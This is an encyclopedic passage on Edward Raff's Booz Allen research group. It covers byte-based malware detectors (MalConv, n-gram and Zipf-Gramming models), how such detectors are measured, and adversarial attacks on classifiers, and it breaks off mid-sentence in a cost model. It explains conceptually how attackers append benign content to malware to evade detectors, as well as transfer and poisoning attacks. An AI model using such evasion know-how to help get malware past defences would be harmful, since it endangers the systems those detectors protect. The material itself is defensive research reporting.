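# Edward Raff and Booz Allen Hamilton's machine learning research group

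## Edward Raff, the Booz Allen group and the malware detection problem

Edward Raff is a computer scientist who led the machine learning research group at Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor, until he moved to the security company CrowdStrike in 2025. The group has published on privacy, fairness, reproducibility and attacks on machine learning models, but its best-known work is on malware, software written to do harm. Much of that work is based on the idea that a model can classify a Windows program as malicious or harmless from the raw bytes of its file, without running it and with little built-in knowledge of the file format. In 2017 the group and its partners introduced MalConv, a neural network that does this for files of about two million bytes.

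### Raff's career and the group's members

Raff earned a bachelor's degree from Purdue University in 2012 and a master's in 2013. He received his doctorate from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in 2018, and wrote his thesis, *Malware Detection and Cyber Security via Compression*, while working at Booz Allen. UMBC lists him as a visiting professor. In a staff profile from before he left, Booz Allen said he developed technical talent, spread new techniques through the firm and worked with clients on problems that off-the-shelf methods could not solve. He also chaired the Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security and maintained JSAT, a machine learning library for Java.

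Raff no longer holds the title "chief scientist", which often accompanies his name. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as a senior director at CrowdStrike since 2025, and his Bluesky account, edwardraffml.bsky.social (2025), lists the same job. Neither gives the month he started. In June 2025, he still listed Booz Allen as his affiliation on *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which released a large benchmark for malware detectors. By November, he listed CrowdStrike on *Zipf-Gramming* (Raff, Curtin and colleagues, 2025), which presented a faster way to build one of the group's detectors. Affiliations on papers can lag behind job changes, so these dates bracket the move only loosely.

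Three of his coauthors on that November paper, Ryan Curtin, Derek Everett and Robert Joyce, listed Booz Allen as their affiliation. Joyce now teaches at UMBC and lists Booz Allen as a former employer. Amol Khanna has also left. Booz Allen (2023) introduced him as a lead machine learning scientist on its adversarial AI team, alongside Everett and Andre Nguyen, but he listed CrowdStrike as his affiliation in January 2026 on *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a paper about deliberate attacks on image classifiers. Raff is also an author of that paper, together with Nguyen, Fred Lu and Amy Wagoner of Booz Allen, so the collaboration continued after the move. It is unclear who leads the group now. UMBC's faculty page still lists Raff as its leader, and Booz Allen's current research page names nobody.

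### What the group was for

In *Fighting Malware with Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the machine learning podcast TWIML, Raff described Booz Allen's business as "renting out people's brains" to companies and government bodies. He said the firm used research to establish its expertise and to train its staff on interesting problems. He made a similar point to a defence reporter, Censer (2020), who wrote in *Booz Allen looks to independent research to differentiate its AI work* that the firm wanted peer-reviewed papers to set it apart from other contractors. Earlier that year, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had awarded Booz Allen a contract worth up to $800 million over five years. Raff also gave a less commercial reason for the research. He said the Pentagon's questions differ from those of universities, and if the firm left them to academia, "we could be waiting several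 extra years."

In *Engineering the Future of Super Intelligence* (the firm now uses "super intelligence" for all AI), Booz Allen counts more than 100 peer-reviewed papers and traces many projects to a client's practical problem, such as an algorithm too slow for the government's data or software that has to run on a truck with no network connection. This is promotional material, but the malware papers support this account. Raff and colleagues report in *Zipf-Gramming* that the US federal government has used one of the team's detectors for several years. The detector had to take up less than 2 megabytes, answer within 10 milliseconds and run on machines of very different ages. Requirements like these help explain why the group kept working on small, fast models after much of the field had turned to large ones.

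The Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a recurring partner on the malware papers from MalConv to *Zipf-Gramming*, belongs to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. According to the NSA (2020), the laboratory was founded in 1957 in partnership with the University of Maryland. Much of its public work concerns quantum computing, but it also has an Advanced Computing Systems team within the NSA's Research Directorate, in a research park next to UMBC. On the MalConv paper, Raff, Jared Sylvester and Robert Brandon each listed both the laboratory and Booz Allen as affiliations.

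Raff often wrote papers with Charles Nicholas of UMBC, which has an agreement that lets Booz Allen staff work with any professor in any department. Jon Barker and Bryan Catanzaro of the chip maker NVIDIA co-wrote the MalConv paper.

### Recognising malware that nobody has seen

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, rules that analysts write by hand to match a small family of malicious files. A signature usually misses new malware, even when it does the same thing as the old malware, because the rule matches details of the old file that an author can change. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine. A widely used detector will therefore meet hundreds of millions of files that no analyst has examined, and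 an expert often needs about ten hours to characterise one malicious file.

Commercial products still depend heavily on signatures. Unlike signatures, a machine learning model trained on enough malicious and benign (harmless) programs may recognise a new malicious program by what it has in common with earlier ones. The similarities it can detect depend on what information about each program it is given.

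One option is dynamic analysis, in which an analyst runs the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains the damage, and records which Windows functions it calls, which files it creates and which servers it contacts. Raff and Nicholas grant that behaviour sounds like the best evidence of intent, but they list several problems with this method. Malware can check whether it is in a virtual machine, for instance by timing instructions that run slowly because the simulation has to intercept them, and can then do nothing harmful. Some malware acts only when a particular application is running alongside it. Disconnecting the program from the internet may change what it does, but leaving it connected lets it attack other people's machines. Analysts can also force a program down chosen paths, but a program with *b* yes-or-no branches may have up to 2<sup>*b*</sup> paths,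 which is about a billion for 30 branches.

Static analysis judges a program from its file without running it, so it needs no virtual machine and the malware gets no chance to change its behaviour. The main obstacle is packing, in which an author compresses or encrypts the original program and wraps it in a new one that unpacks and starts the original when run. The file a static detector examines is then mostly wrapper. The detector cannot flag every packed file, because honest developers also pack their software to save space or hinder copying. Raff and Nicholas point to a large 2020 study by Aghakhani and colleagues, which found that models could still separate packed malware from packed benign files if the training data covered the packing tools and the tools were not too novel. Many researchers had assumed that packing defeated static analysis altogether.

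The group's byte-based detectors are static. In the MalConv paper, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) wrote that a long-term solution would probably also need a dynamic component, which they left out because of the added complexity.

### Inside a Windows program

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file opens with a short header inherited from MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows, which ends with a pointer to the PE header. The PE header can sit anywhere in the file. It contains pointers to everything else: sections of machine code, sections of data, resources such as images, and a table of the outside functions that the program uses. The order of these parts hardly matters. A malware author can move whole sections, or shuffle the functions within the code, without changing how the program runs, as long as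 they correct the addresses. Raff and colleagues considered this freedom of arrangement the most important of the format's odd spatial properties for MalConv to handle.

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and its meaning depends on context. The byte 116 is the letter "t" in text and a mid-grey dot in a greyscale image, but in code for Intel-type processors it can be an instruction to jump elsewhere if two values are equal. The byte 117 is "u" in text and a practically identical grey in an image, but in code it can be the instruction to jump if the two values are *not* equal. So a model cannot assume that numerically close bytes have similar meanings, as it reasonably could with the brightness of pixels.

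Methods from image and language processing also assume that, as Raff told TWIML, "things near each other are related", but in a program, a jump or a pointer can connect two distant places. The files are long, and a single example can be a 30-megabyte application. Despite that length, a malware detector gets only one label per file, malicious or benign, whereas a translation model learns from every word it predicts.

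Software that parses the PE format can do some of this work for the model by extracting the header fields and the table of imported functions. But parsers are written for files that follow the specification, and malware authors, in Raff's words, "don't need to abide by the rules". A model that reads raw bytes avoids this problem because it doesn't need the file to be parsed.

The simplest feature that a model can take from raw bytes is the byte n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive bytes. A file that begins 77, 90, 144, 0, 3 starts with three 3-grams: 77-90-144, 90-144-0 and 144-0-3. The detector records whether each n-gram on a fixed list is present in the file, but generally not how often it occurs. Curtin, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intermediate N-Gramming* that an n-gram may occur a great many times in a few files and nowhere else, in which case it gives little information about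 the rest. There are 256<sup>*n*</sup> possible n-grams, or about 16.8 million 3-grams and 18 quintillion 8-grams, so the builder of a detector has to choose a small subset, usually starting from the most common.

### Uncertain labels and changing software

To train a detector, researchers need files already labeled as malicious or benign. Experts are too slow to label millions of files, so researchers use labels from antivirus products instead. They usually get these from VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 such products on each file.

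Antivirus products disagree, so researchers have to decide how many must flag a file before they label it malicious. Some have required more than 30% of the products, others as few as four. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues required five products with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another. They labeled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They waited because verdicts change as vendors update their products, and some files that look clean on the first day turn out to be malicious. Like many other researchers, they discarded files that met neither standard.

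Raff and Nicholas object to discarding the middle group, which contains benign programs that look suspicious and malware that most products miss. These are the files on which a better detector would show its advantage, and leaving them out inflates measured accuracy. The use of antivirus verdicts as labels also introduces circularity, because a model trained on them learns in part to imitate antivirus products and scores higher for doing so on a test that uses the same kind of label.

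Benign files are a problem too, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the software in the world. Many researchers used the programs on a fresh installation of Windows. Their models learned to look for text such as "Microsoft Windows" and to treat everything from other makers as malware. Raff and Nicholas found this flaw in almost all the papers they surveyed, apart from those by companies with private collections. They concluded that earlier researchers may have significantly overestimated their models' accuracy.

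Even a well-trained malware detector gets worse over time because the population of programs changes after training ends, a problem called concept drift. Benign software changes as developers adopt new compilers and libraries. Malware changes faster because its authors deliberately alter it to escape detection. A fair test therefore uses files that are newer than the training data. A random split lets the model train on files from the same weeks as the test files, an advantage it will never have in use.

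### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each file a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold. At a rate of 1%, a detector that scans a million benign files raises 10,000 false alarms. If it also scans 1,000 malicious files and catches 950 of them, fewer than 9% of its alarms are real. If it caught the same 950 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, almost half of its alarms would be real.

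A second measure, AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. It does not depend on any one threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. If two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign files score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious file scores higher in five of the six malicious-benign pairs, so the AUC is 83%.

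Unlike AUC, PR AUC takes into account how rare malware is. It is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against recall (the share of malware caught) as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives a PR AUC roughly equal to the proportion of malware in the data, which is about 0.1% in the example above and 50% in a collection that is half malicious. Research collections are often half malicious, including EMBER2024's main training and test sets. On such a collection, the detector with the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99% without any change to the detector itself.

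The right threshold depends on the job. An investigator searching a compromised network for any trace of malware can tolerate many more false alarms than someone running a tool that blocks programs on office computers. Raff and colleagues' detector serves as a first filter for both kinds of user, and *Zipf-Gramming* recommends that each set their own threshold.

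## Detecting malware from raw bytes with MalConv and byte n-grams

MalConv and the group's byte n-gram model both turn the bytes of a file into a single score. MalConv learns its own patterns over windows of 500 bytes, while the n-gram model checks for much shorter sequences from a fixed list. In 2017 the group presented MalConv as the more promising model. But the detector the US federal government has used for several years is an n-gram model, and much of the group's later work aimed to make such models faster to build.

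### How MalConv scores a file

MalConv first replaces each byte of a program with eight numbers from a table that has one row for each byte value and one for the end of the file. Training sets these numbers, so bytes 116 and 117 need not have similar rows just because they are numerically close.

The network then divides the file into non-overlapping 500-byte windows, 2,400 for this file and 4,000 for a file at the 2-million-byte limit. It applies 128 convolutional filters, which are small learned pattern detectors, to every window. One half of each filter measures how well the window matches a pattern, and the other half produces a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the result and can mute it, a design called gating. That gives 307,200 responses for this file. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter, which leaves 128 numbers however long the file is. A final part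 of the network computes the score from these numbers.

Raff and colleagues reported in 2017 that MalConv had 134,632 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This looks like an error, because the filters alone need 1,024,000 weights. Each of the 128 filters has two halves, and each half needs a weight for each of the eight numbers that represent a byte, at each of 500 positions. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at about 1 million.

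Max-pooling suits Windows programs because it ignores position. If a malware author moves a section of code to the end of the file, and the distance is a multiple of 500 bytes, the windows covering it produce the same responses and max-pooling keeps the same maximum values. At other distances, the windows cut the section in different places. Later versions use 512-byte windows, which work better because programs align their code on powers of two.

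Averaging the responses would also give 128 numbers, but it would dilute a revealing feature that occurs only once in a file. If one window in 4,000 gives a response of 1 and the others give 0, the average is 0.00025 and the maximum is 1. Max-pooling also did better than averaging in the team's tests.

The team tried many other designs before settling on this shallow one. Networks with up to 13 layers and narrower filters did worse. Training on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes saved memory and gave accuracies of up to 95%, but accuracy often dropped to 65–80% on new files. Much of a malicious program is code that any program might contain, so a network that learns to label every chunk malicious ends up memorising its training files.

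Batch normalisation also failed, which surprised the team. This standard technique rescales a layer's outputs during training to a common average and spread, and it usually helps networks learn. With it, MalConv never got above 60% accuracy on the training files, and on new files it never beat the 50% expected from guessing. The team rebuilt the network in four software libraries and got the same result each time.

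They hypothesise that batch normalisation assumes outputs follow a single bell curve, as they roughly do in image networks. A program mixes text, code and pictures, and the outputs of MalConv's filters were distributed much more irregularly. Short chunks mostly contain one kind of content, and networks with batch normalisation did learn to fit those. But they still scored 50% on new files, so the mixture of content is at best part of the explanation.

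### MalConv against n-grams in 2017

Raff's colleagues at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences had already seen a detector succeed in the lab and fail in use. He and James Holt of the laboratory describe this in "Malware Bytes", an article in the 2024 *Cyber Analytics Research* issue of The Next Wave, the NSA's research magazine. The laboratory took up malware detection in 2012 and began with byte n-grams because published papers reported accuracies above 99%. At the end of the first field trial, the users complained that the system labeled everything as malware and said they did not want to keep it. The system failed because all its benign training files came from a clean installation of Windows, a common flaw.

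The team trained MalConv only on files from Group B, a collection that an antivirus company had supplied as typical of real machines. They tested it on 77,349 other files from Group B and on 65,821 from Group A, which combines a Windows installation and some common applications with malware from the public archive VirusShare. They gave more weight to the Group A results because those files came from a different source than the training files. The accuracies below count malicious and benign files equally.

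| Test files | Training files | MalConv accuracy | MalConv AUC | N-gram accuracy | N-gram AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400,000 | 88.1 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 98.4 |
| Group A | 2 million | 94.0 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 93.4 |
| Group B | 400,000 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| Group B | 2 million | 90.9 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 97.0 |

With 400,000 training files, the n-gram model did better than MalConv on Group B and about as well on Group A. With 2 million, MalConv had the higher AUC on both groups, but the n-gram model was still slightly more accurate on Group B. Since accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not, MalConv probably ranked the Group B files better but had a less suitable threshold.

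Raff and colleagues concluded that MalConv had more capacity to learn from extra data. The n-gram model's results on Group A support this, since it got worse with five times as much training data, presumably because it fitted the antivirus company's files too closely. But MalConv's AUC on Group A also fell slightly. With 400,000 training files, a much simpler network that used only the PE header was more accurate than MalConv on Group A, at 90.8%, but its accuracy fell to 83.7% on Group B.

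To see what MalConv relied on, Raff and colleagues located the windows that max-pooling selected in 224 files from Group A. The header supplied 61% of the windows that counted towards a malicious verdict and 58% of those that counted towards a benign one, whereas earlier n-gram models had drawn almost everything from the header. About another 13% came from the resources section, which holds icons and sometimes code, and a similar share came from the main code sections. These percentages do not measure how much each window moved the score.

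### Training on whole files

Training MalConv on the 2 million files took a month and used all eight graphics processors of an NVIDIA DGX-1 server, with 128 GB of memory between them. Other researchers who built on MalConv shortened the input to save memory, in one case to 100 KB.

The memory is used to store intermediate results for calculating the gradient, which measures how each parameter affects the error. Software normally stores all of these results, including 512,000 filter responses for a file of 2 million bytes. But max-pooling discards all but 128 of those responses. The rest don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero and they don't need to be stored.

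Raff and colleagues stopped memory use from growing with file length by splitting training into two steps. The network first scans the file in overlapping chunks without storing anything for the gradient, recording only each filter's strongest response so far and its position. It then copies the 128 windows at those positions into a new sequence of at most 65,536 bytes and trains on that sequence in the usual way.

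They tested this on Ember2018, a public benchmark with 600,000 training files and 200,000 newer test files, the largest of them 271 MB. Memory use fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB. One pass through the training data took 1 hour 10 minutes instead of 21 hours 29 minutes, even though the network now processed whole files, 1.4 times as much data. Detection hardly changed, with AUC going from 97.19 to 97.29 and accuracy from 91.27% to 91.14%. The bytes after the first 2 million evidently added little on this benchmark, but covering them stops malware authors from hiding code there.

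The savings left room for a larger design. In MalConv, each filter picks its strongest window without regard to the rest of the file. But encryption code, for example, is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the user's files, as ransomware does. The new design, global channel gating, uses a second network to summarise the whole file as a list of numbers *g*. It then multiplies the filter responses *x<sub>t</sub>* at each position *t* by

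σ(*x<sub>t</sub>* · tanh(*W*<sup>T</sup>*g*)),

where *W* is a learned matrix and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Responses that the summary makes less relevant shrink before max-pooling picks the winners. In one malicious file, the second network had picked up web addresses for remote control of the malware. With the gate, ten filters selected code for connecting to the internet, thousands of bytes away, which no filter had selected without it.

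This version reached an accuracy of 93.29% and an AUC of 98.04. It still performed worse than models that use features designed by experts, which had an AUC of 99.6 on the same benchmark.

### Why the government's detector uses n-grams

In the MalConv paper, Raff and colleagues called n-grams brittle, because changing one byte removes every n-gram that contains it. They still chose n-grams for government use because, as *Zipf-Gramming* explains, they found no other approach that met their limits on size, speed and response time. An n-gram model needs no graphics processor, and many of the machines it must run on don't have one. It also needs no parser, and even a simple one for machine code would be too slow for the volume of data. Holt and Raff write in *The Next Wave* that some government missions require a judgment on every file, and that a score that ranks files is more useful for this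 than the yes or no that many antivirus products give.

To build the model, the team collects the most common n-grams in the training files and fits a logistic regression. Each n-gram present in a file adds a positive or negative weight to a total, and a fixed formula converts the total into the probability that the file is malware. A penalty during fitting pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the team drops those n-grams. The detector is then a list of n-grams and weights that a few lines of code can apply.

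Finding the common n-grams is the step that takes the most computation. *KiloGrams* (Raff, Fleming and colleagues, 2019) does it in two passes over the data. In the first pass, the program hashes each n-gram to one of about 2.1 billion counters and adds one to that counter, without storing the n-gram. Different n-grams can share a counter, but the counters for very common n-grams still reach high values. In the second pass, the program tracks only the n-grams that belong to the highest counters. This took at most 12 hours on 2 million files, while the team's older code had needed a month for 6-grams.

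This method let the team test much longer n-grams than before. Of the lengths from 8 to 1,024 bytes, 8 gave the best results, although many researchers had expected longer n-grams to work better because a single instruction for an Intel-type processor can take up 15 bytes. The 8-gram model had an accuracy of 98.2% and an AUC of 99.8. It used the same 2 million training files as MalConv but different test files, so their scores are not directly comparable.

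The 8-gram model still reached 97.6% on files two to three years newer, and Raff and Nicholas say n-gram features remain useful for a surprisingly long time. But the newer files came from the 2017 edition of Ember, which its makers acknowledged was easy and on which MalConv also scored an AUC of 99.8. The result is therefore weaker evidence against concept drift than it first appears.

Long n-grams were useful to analysts, who could often see what they meant. One 64-gram, for instance, was code that hid the name of a Windows function by assembling it piece by piece. Raff and colleagues also turned n-grams into rules for Yara, a standard tool for matching patterns in files. Their rules for individual malware families had a median false positive rate of 0.0065%, compared with 0.1595% for rules from an existing generator.

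### Zipf-Gramming

KiloGrams eventually became too slow as well. The deployed model used 8-grams from about 2.5 million files and took three or four days to build, so the team could not enlarge the training set and still update the model promptly. KiloGrams counts n-grams in a table that takes up at least 8 GB of memory, and each n-gram's counter is at an unpredictable place in the table. In a simple test on a table of that size, Raff and colleagues measured 0.1 GB per second for random updates and 10 GB per second for sequential ones.

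Zipf-Gramming speeds up the search by skipping most of the updates. There are 256<sup>6</sup>, or about 281 trillion, possible 6-grams. A few are very common, and most of the others occur ten times or fewer, if at all. The team models this distribution with Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

Because the frequencies are so uneven, a random sample is enough to find the common n-grams. If the program counts one position in 100, an n-gram that occurs a million times gets a count of about 10,000, while one that occurs ten times usually gets none. The program makes mistakes mainly near the cut-off, where the n-grams are almost equally frequent and it matters little which ones it keeps.

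The program jumps ahead by random distances because executable files align their contents at regular intervals, so counting at fixed steps, such as every hundredth position, would give a biased sample. It takes the distances from a small precomputed table to avoid calculating them as it runs. A small cache adds up repeated occurrences of an n-gram and passes the total to the main counters only when another n-gram takes its place. Like KiloGrams, the program makes two passes, and it uses skipping and the cache in both.

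The team estimated that KiloGrams would need a month to process 5.1 million files, or 6.6 terabytes. Zipf-Gramming took four hours to extract the 10 million most common 6-grams, from which the logistic regression kept 33,000. Sampling lowered accuracy only slightly. On five file types, models built from sampled counts and from exact counts differed in AUC by 0.03 to 1.85 points.

The team then compared the new model with the old one on files from nine months after deployment and on a challenge set of malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged when they first appeared. Win32 and Win64 are 32-bit and 64-bit Windows programs, and .NET is a Microsoft software platform.

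| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Later files, Win32 | 92.02 | 96.15 |
| Later files, Win64 | 64.43 | 94.58 |
| Later files, .NET | 97.60 | 94.59 |
| Challenge set, Win32 | 32.45 | 49.03 |
| Challenge set, Win64 | 0.81 | 36.04 |
| Challenge set, .NET | 0.14 | 79.94 |

The scores for later files are AUCs, but those for the challenge set are probably detection rates, since AUC requires benign files and the set has none. If so, the new model still missed about half of the Win32 challenge files and almost two-thirds of the Win64 ones, but the old model had missed nearly all of the Win64 and .NET files. The new model scored lower than the old one only on later .NET files.

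It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra training data, because the new model also used 6-grams instead of 8-grams and started from ten times as many candidates. A large training set does not guarantee a good model. Zipf-Gramming took just over a day to process the 19.4 million files in a public collection from the security company Sophos, but the resulting model scored only 1.55 on the Win32 challenge files. Its AUC on the team's standard test was 85.40, compared with 96.00 for the model built from the smaller internal collection.

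### Byte-based detection in 2026

*Hamm-Grams* (Everett, Raff and Holt, July 2026) addresses the brittleness that the MalConv paper criticised by adding wildcards to n-grams. All three researchers were part of the earlier collaboration and are now at Amazon and CrowdStrike. Two different Intel-type instructions can both set the same register to zero, for example, so one common sequence can appear as either 55 29 D2 89 E5 or 55 31 D2 89 E5 (in hexadecimal). An ordinary 5-gram matches only one of these, while the "hamm-gram" 55 ? D2 89 E5 matches both.

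To find such patterns without comparing every pair of n-grams, the program groups them using a hash function that tends to give the same value to n-grams that differ in few positions. Within each group, it merges the closest n-grams and puts wildcards where they differ, up to a set limit. A third pass through the data then counts how often each pattern occurs.

Everett and colleagues compared hamm-grams with n-grams on Ember2018, using 100,000 features of length 8 and allowing up to two wildcards in each hamm-gram. They measured AUC only at false positive rates below 0.1%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. Hamm-grams scored 0.746 and n-grams 0.684. On PDF files, with 10,000 features, hamm-grams scored 0.985 and n-grams 0.957. Hamm-grams therefore look like an improvement for small detectors, but Everett and colleagues did not compare them with MalConv or report a deployment.

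Other researchers have used transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained one called MalwareFormer on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It had an accuracy of 98.35% and a false positive rate of 1.94%. On the same files, MalConv had 95.71% and 3.56%, and a network from the antivirus company Avast had 97.98% and 2.46%. The short input puts MalConv at a disadvantage, since its strength is being able to process a whole file. The paper does not report a separate test on files newer than the training data.

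Avast's researchers found that max-pooling did 20% worse than averaging on files of up to 512 KB. In reply, Raff and colleagues trained Avast's design with max-pooling on files of any length and got an accuracy of 85.8%. A 20% improvement on that would exceed 100%, so they argued that averaging must help less when files are long. They did not test averaging because their memory-saving method works only with max-pooling.

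Packed software remains a problem for the newest byte-based detectors. Eljamal and Hendawi grouped their test files by how random the bytes looked. In the most random group, mostly packed or encrypted content, MalwareFormer missed 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files. Its overall accuracy on this group was still 99.06% because nearly all the files were malicious.

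## Attacks on classifiers and the cost of robust models

Researchers outside the group showed in 2018 that they could alter malware so that MalConv missed it. This was an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to make a model err by altering its inputs or training data, or to extract information from it. A robust model resists such attacks but is usually less accurate. Raff and his colleagues built robust versions of their own detectors that same year, but by 2023 he and two coauthors were advising most companies not to build robust models. Whether that advice is right depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

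### Detectors with no negative weights

In an ordinary detector, some features raise a file's score and others, typical of benign software, lower it. This is a weakness because an attacker can add benign features to a malicious file to lower its score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) removed this weakness in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by forbidding negative weights.

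Suppose a detector checks for three features and raises an alarm when the total is 2 or more. Each letter below is 1 if the file has that feature and 0 if it does not:

score = 2*a* + *b* − 3*c*

A malicious file with the first two features scores 3, which triggers the alarm. If its author adds the third, the score drops to 0 and the file passes. When negative weights are forbidden, training can push the third weight down to zero but no further:

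score = 2*a* + *b* + 0*c*

The file now scores 3 whatever its author adds. To lower the score, the author must remove one of the first two features, which the program may need in order to work. Benign features still help set the alarm threshold during training, but those in a new file do not affect how it is classified.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network if the weights of its last layer and the inputs to that layer are never negative. MalConv suits this well because new content can raise a filter's strongest response but cannot lower it.

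Fleshman and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew everything about the model and its training data but could only add content to a file. Of 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% got past the ordinary MalConv and 0.6% got past the non-negative version. They traced the 0.6% to the way MalConv pads short files and proposed a simple fix. For the n-gram model, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

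The cost shows up when nobody is attacking. All figures in this table are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 98.1 | 2.8 |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4 | 95.3 | 11.2 |
| N-gram model | 95.5 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| Non-negative n-gram model | 91.1 | 95.5 | 11.5 |

Accuracy fell by less than five points, but the share of malware missed rose fourfold for MalConv and almost ninefold for the n-gram model. Fleshman and colleagues considered this acceptable because security companies generally prefer a missed file to a false alarm. However, the non-negative models did not raise noticeably fewer false alarms, and a slightly smaller share of their alarms were real. The team suggested that a company could run the ordinary model day to day and switch to the non-negative one when it sees signs of an attack. This could avoid most of the extra misses,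 but the team did not test it.

The defence does not cover packing, which the team left to dynamic analysis, or malware authors who rewrite a program to remove whatever looks malicious. The team argued that blocking added content is still worthwhile because it takes away the attacker's easiest option. They cited a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading detectors of malicious PDFs relied on additions alone.

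Non-negative weights work best when attackers have a reason to disguise only one class as the other. Nobody wants a benign program to look malicious or ordinary email to look like spam. On two collections of email, the method stopped attacks that add words to spam, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other. With images, an attacker can change any pixel and may want to turn any label into any other. On images, the method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but stronger attacks defeated it.

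### Attackers without the victim's data

Few real attackers know everything about the model they want to fool. In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the model trains a substitute, finds inputs that fool it and hopes that they also fool the victim. In most earlier studies, the substitute and the victim had learned the same classes from exactly the same data. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, since companies often discuss the kind of model they use but rarely share their labeled data.

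The team, which included Raff, trained pairs of image classifiers and varied how many classes and training images each pair shared. Each model learned from half of the available images, so the amount of training data stayed the same as the overlap changed. The attacker could not query the victim and had only one attempt. The team measured the attack's success by the drop in the victim's accuracy.

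If attacks work better when the two models share more, as one would expect, the correlations below should all be positive. A correlation of 1 means that attack success rises in perfect step with the overlap, and −1 means that it falls in perfect step as the overlap grows.

| Image collection | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
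| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Two of the eight are negative, and Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain why. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more from run to run when the models shared few classes. An attacker with a single attempt would therefore have trouble predicting whether it would work. The team then developed a more predictable version of the attack, which a defender can use to estimate the risk.

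Richards and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a standard way to make a model robust by including attacked examples in its training data. On Mini-ImageNet, when the attacker and victim shared few classes, an adversarially trained victim could be up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than an ordinary model. They suggest that the training had prepared the victim only for attacks built from data like its own.

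These experiments used images, although malware was one of the team's motivations. Antivirus companies divide malware into families in very different ways, so an attacker may not know which classes a family classifier uses. A detector like MalConv has only two classes, malicious and benign, and every attacker knows both, so only the results on shared data are relevant to such detectors.

### The case against robust models

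Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should spend their money on accuracy and ordinary security rather than on robust models. Michel Benaroch is at Syracuse University and Andrew Farris is at Booz Allen. A conference on AI ethics published the paper in October 2025, after Raff had moved to CrowdStrike, with the same equations and case studies as the 2023 version.

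They divide attacks into three types. Poisoning tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Inversion uses a model's answers or parameters to recover its training data or to copy the model. Evasion alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as in the attacks on MalConv. The attacker may know everything about the model and its data (white-box), know some of the details (grey-box), or only be able to submit inputs and see the answers (black-box). Each combination gets one of four verdicts:

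| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against them. "Solvable" attacks can work, but they already have a good remedy that does not require a robust model. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that they are not worth the attacker's trouble. The verdicts are the researchers' own judgments, and the published version adds that they apply to an average company.

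They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. A person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis, for example, could more easily change the patient's record. They recommend differential privacy against inversion. It adds carefully chosen randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person, and the US Census Bureau, Google and Microsoft have used it. A company can defend against poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which exposes later tampering. It can also go back to an earlier copy of the data.

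Raff and colleagues argue that the remaining case, evasion by attackers with limited knowledge, often fails. They cite the transfer study for a success rate of 33% or lower, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The study reports 35% in one setting, which is a small difference, but all its results come from images.

One of their eight case studies is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals passed the check with stolen identities and obtained $77 million. The researchers propose registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. The office would then no longer depend on face recognition, so the model's robustness would not matter.

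### Working through the cost model

The general argument rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and an error on an attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

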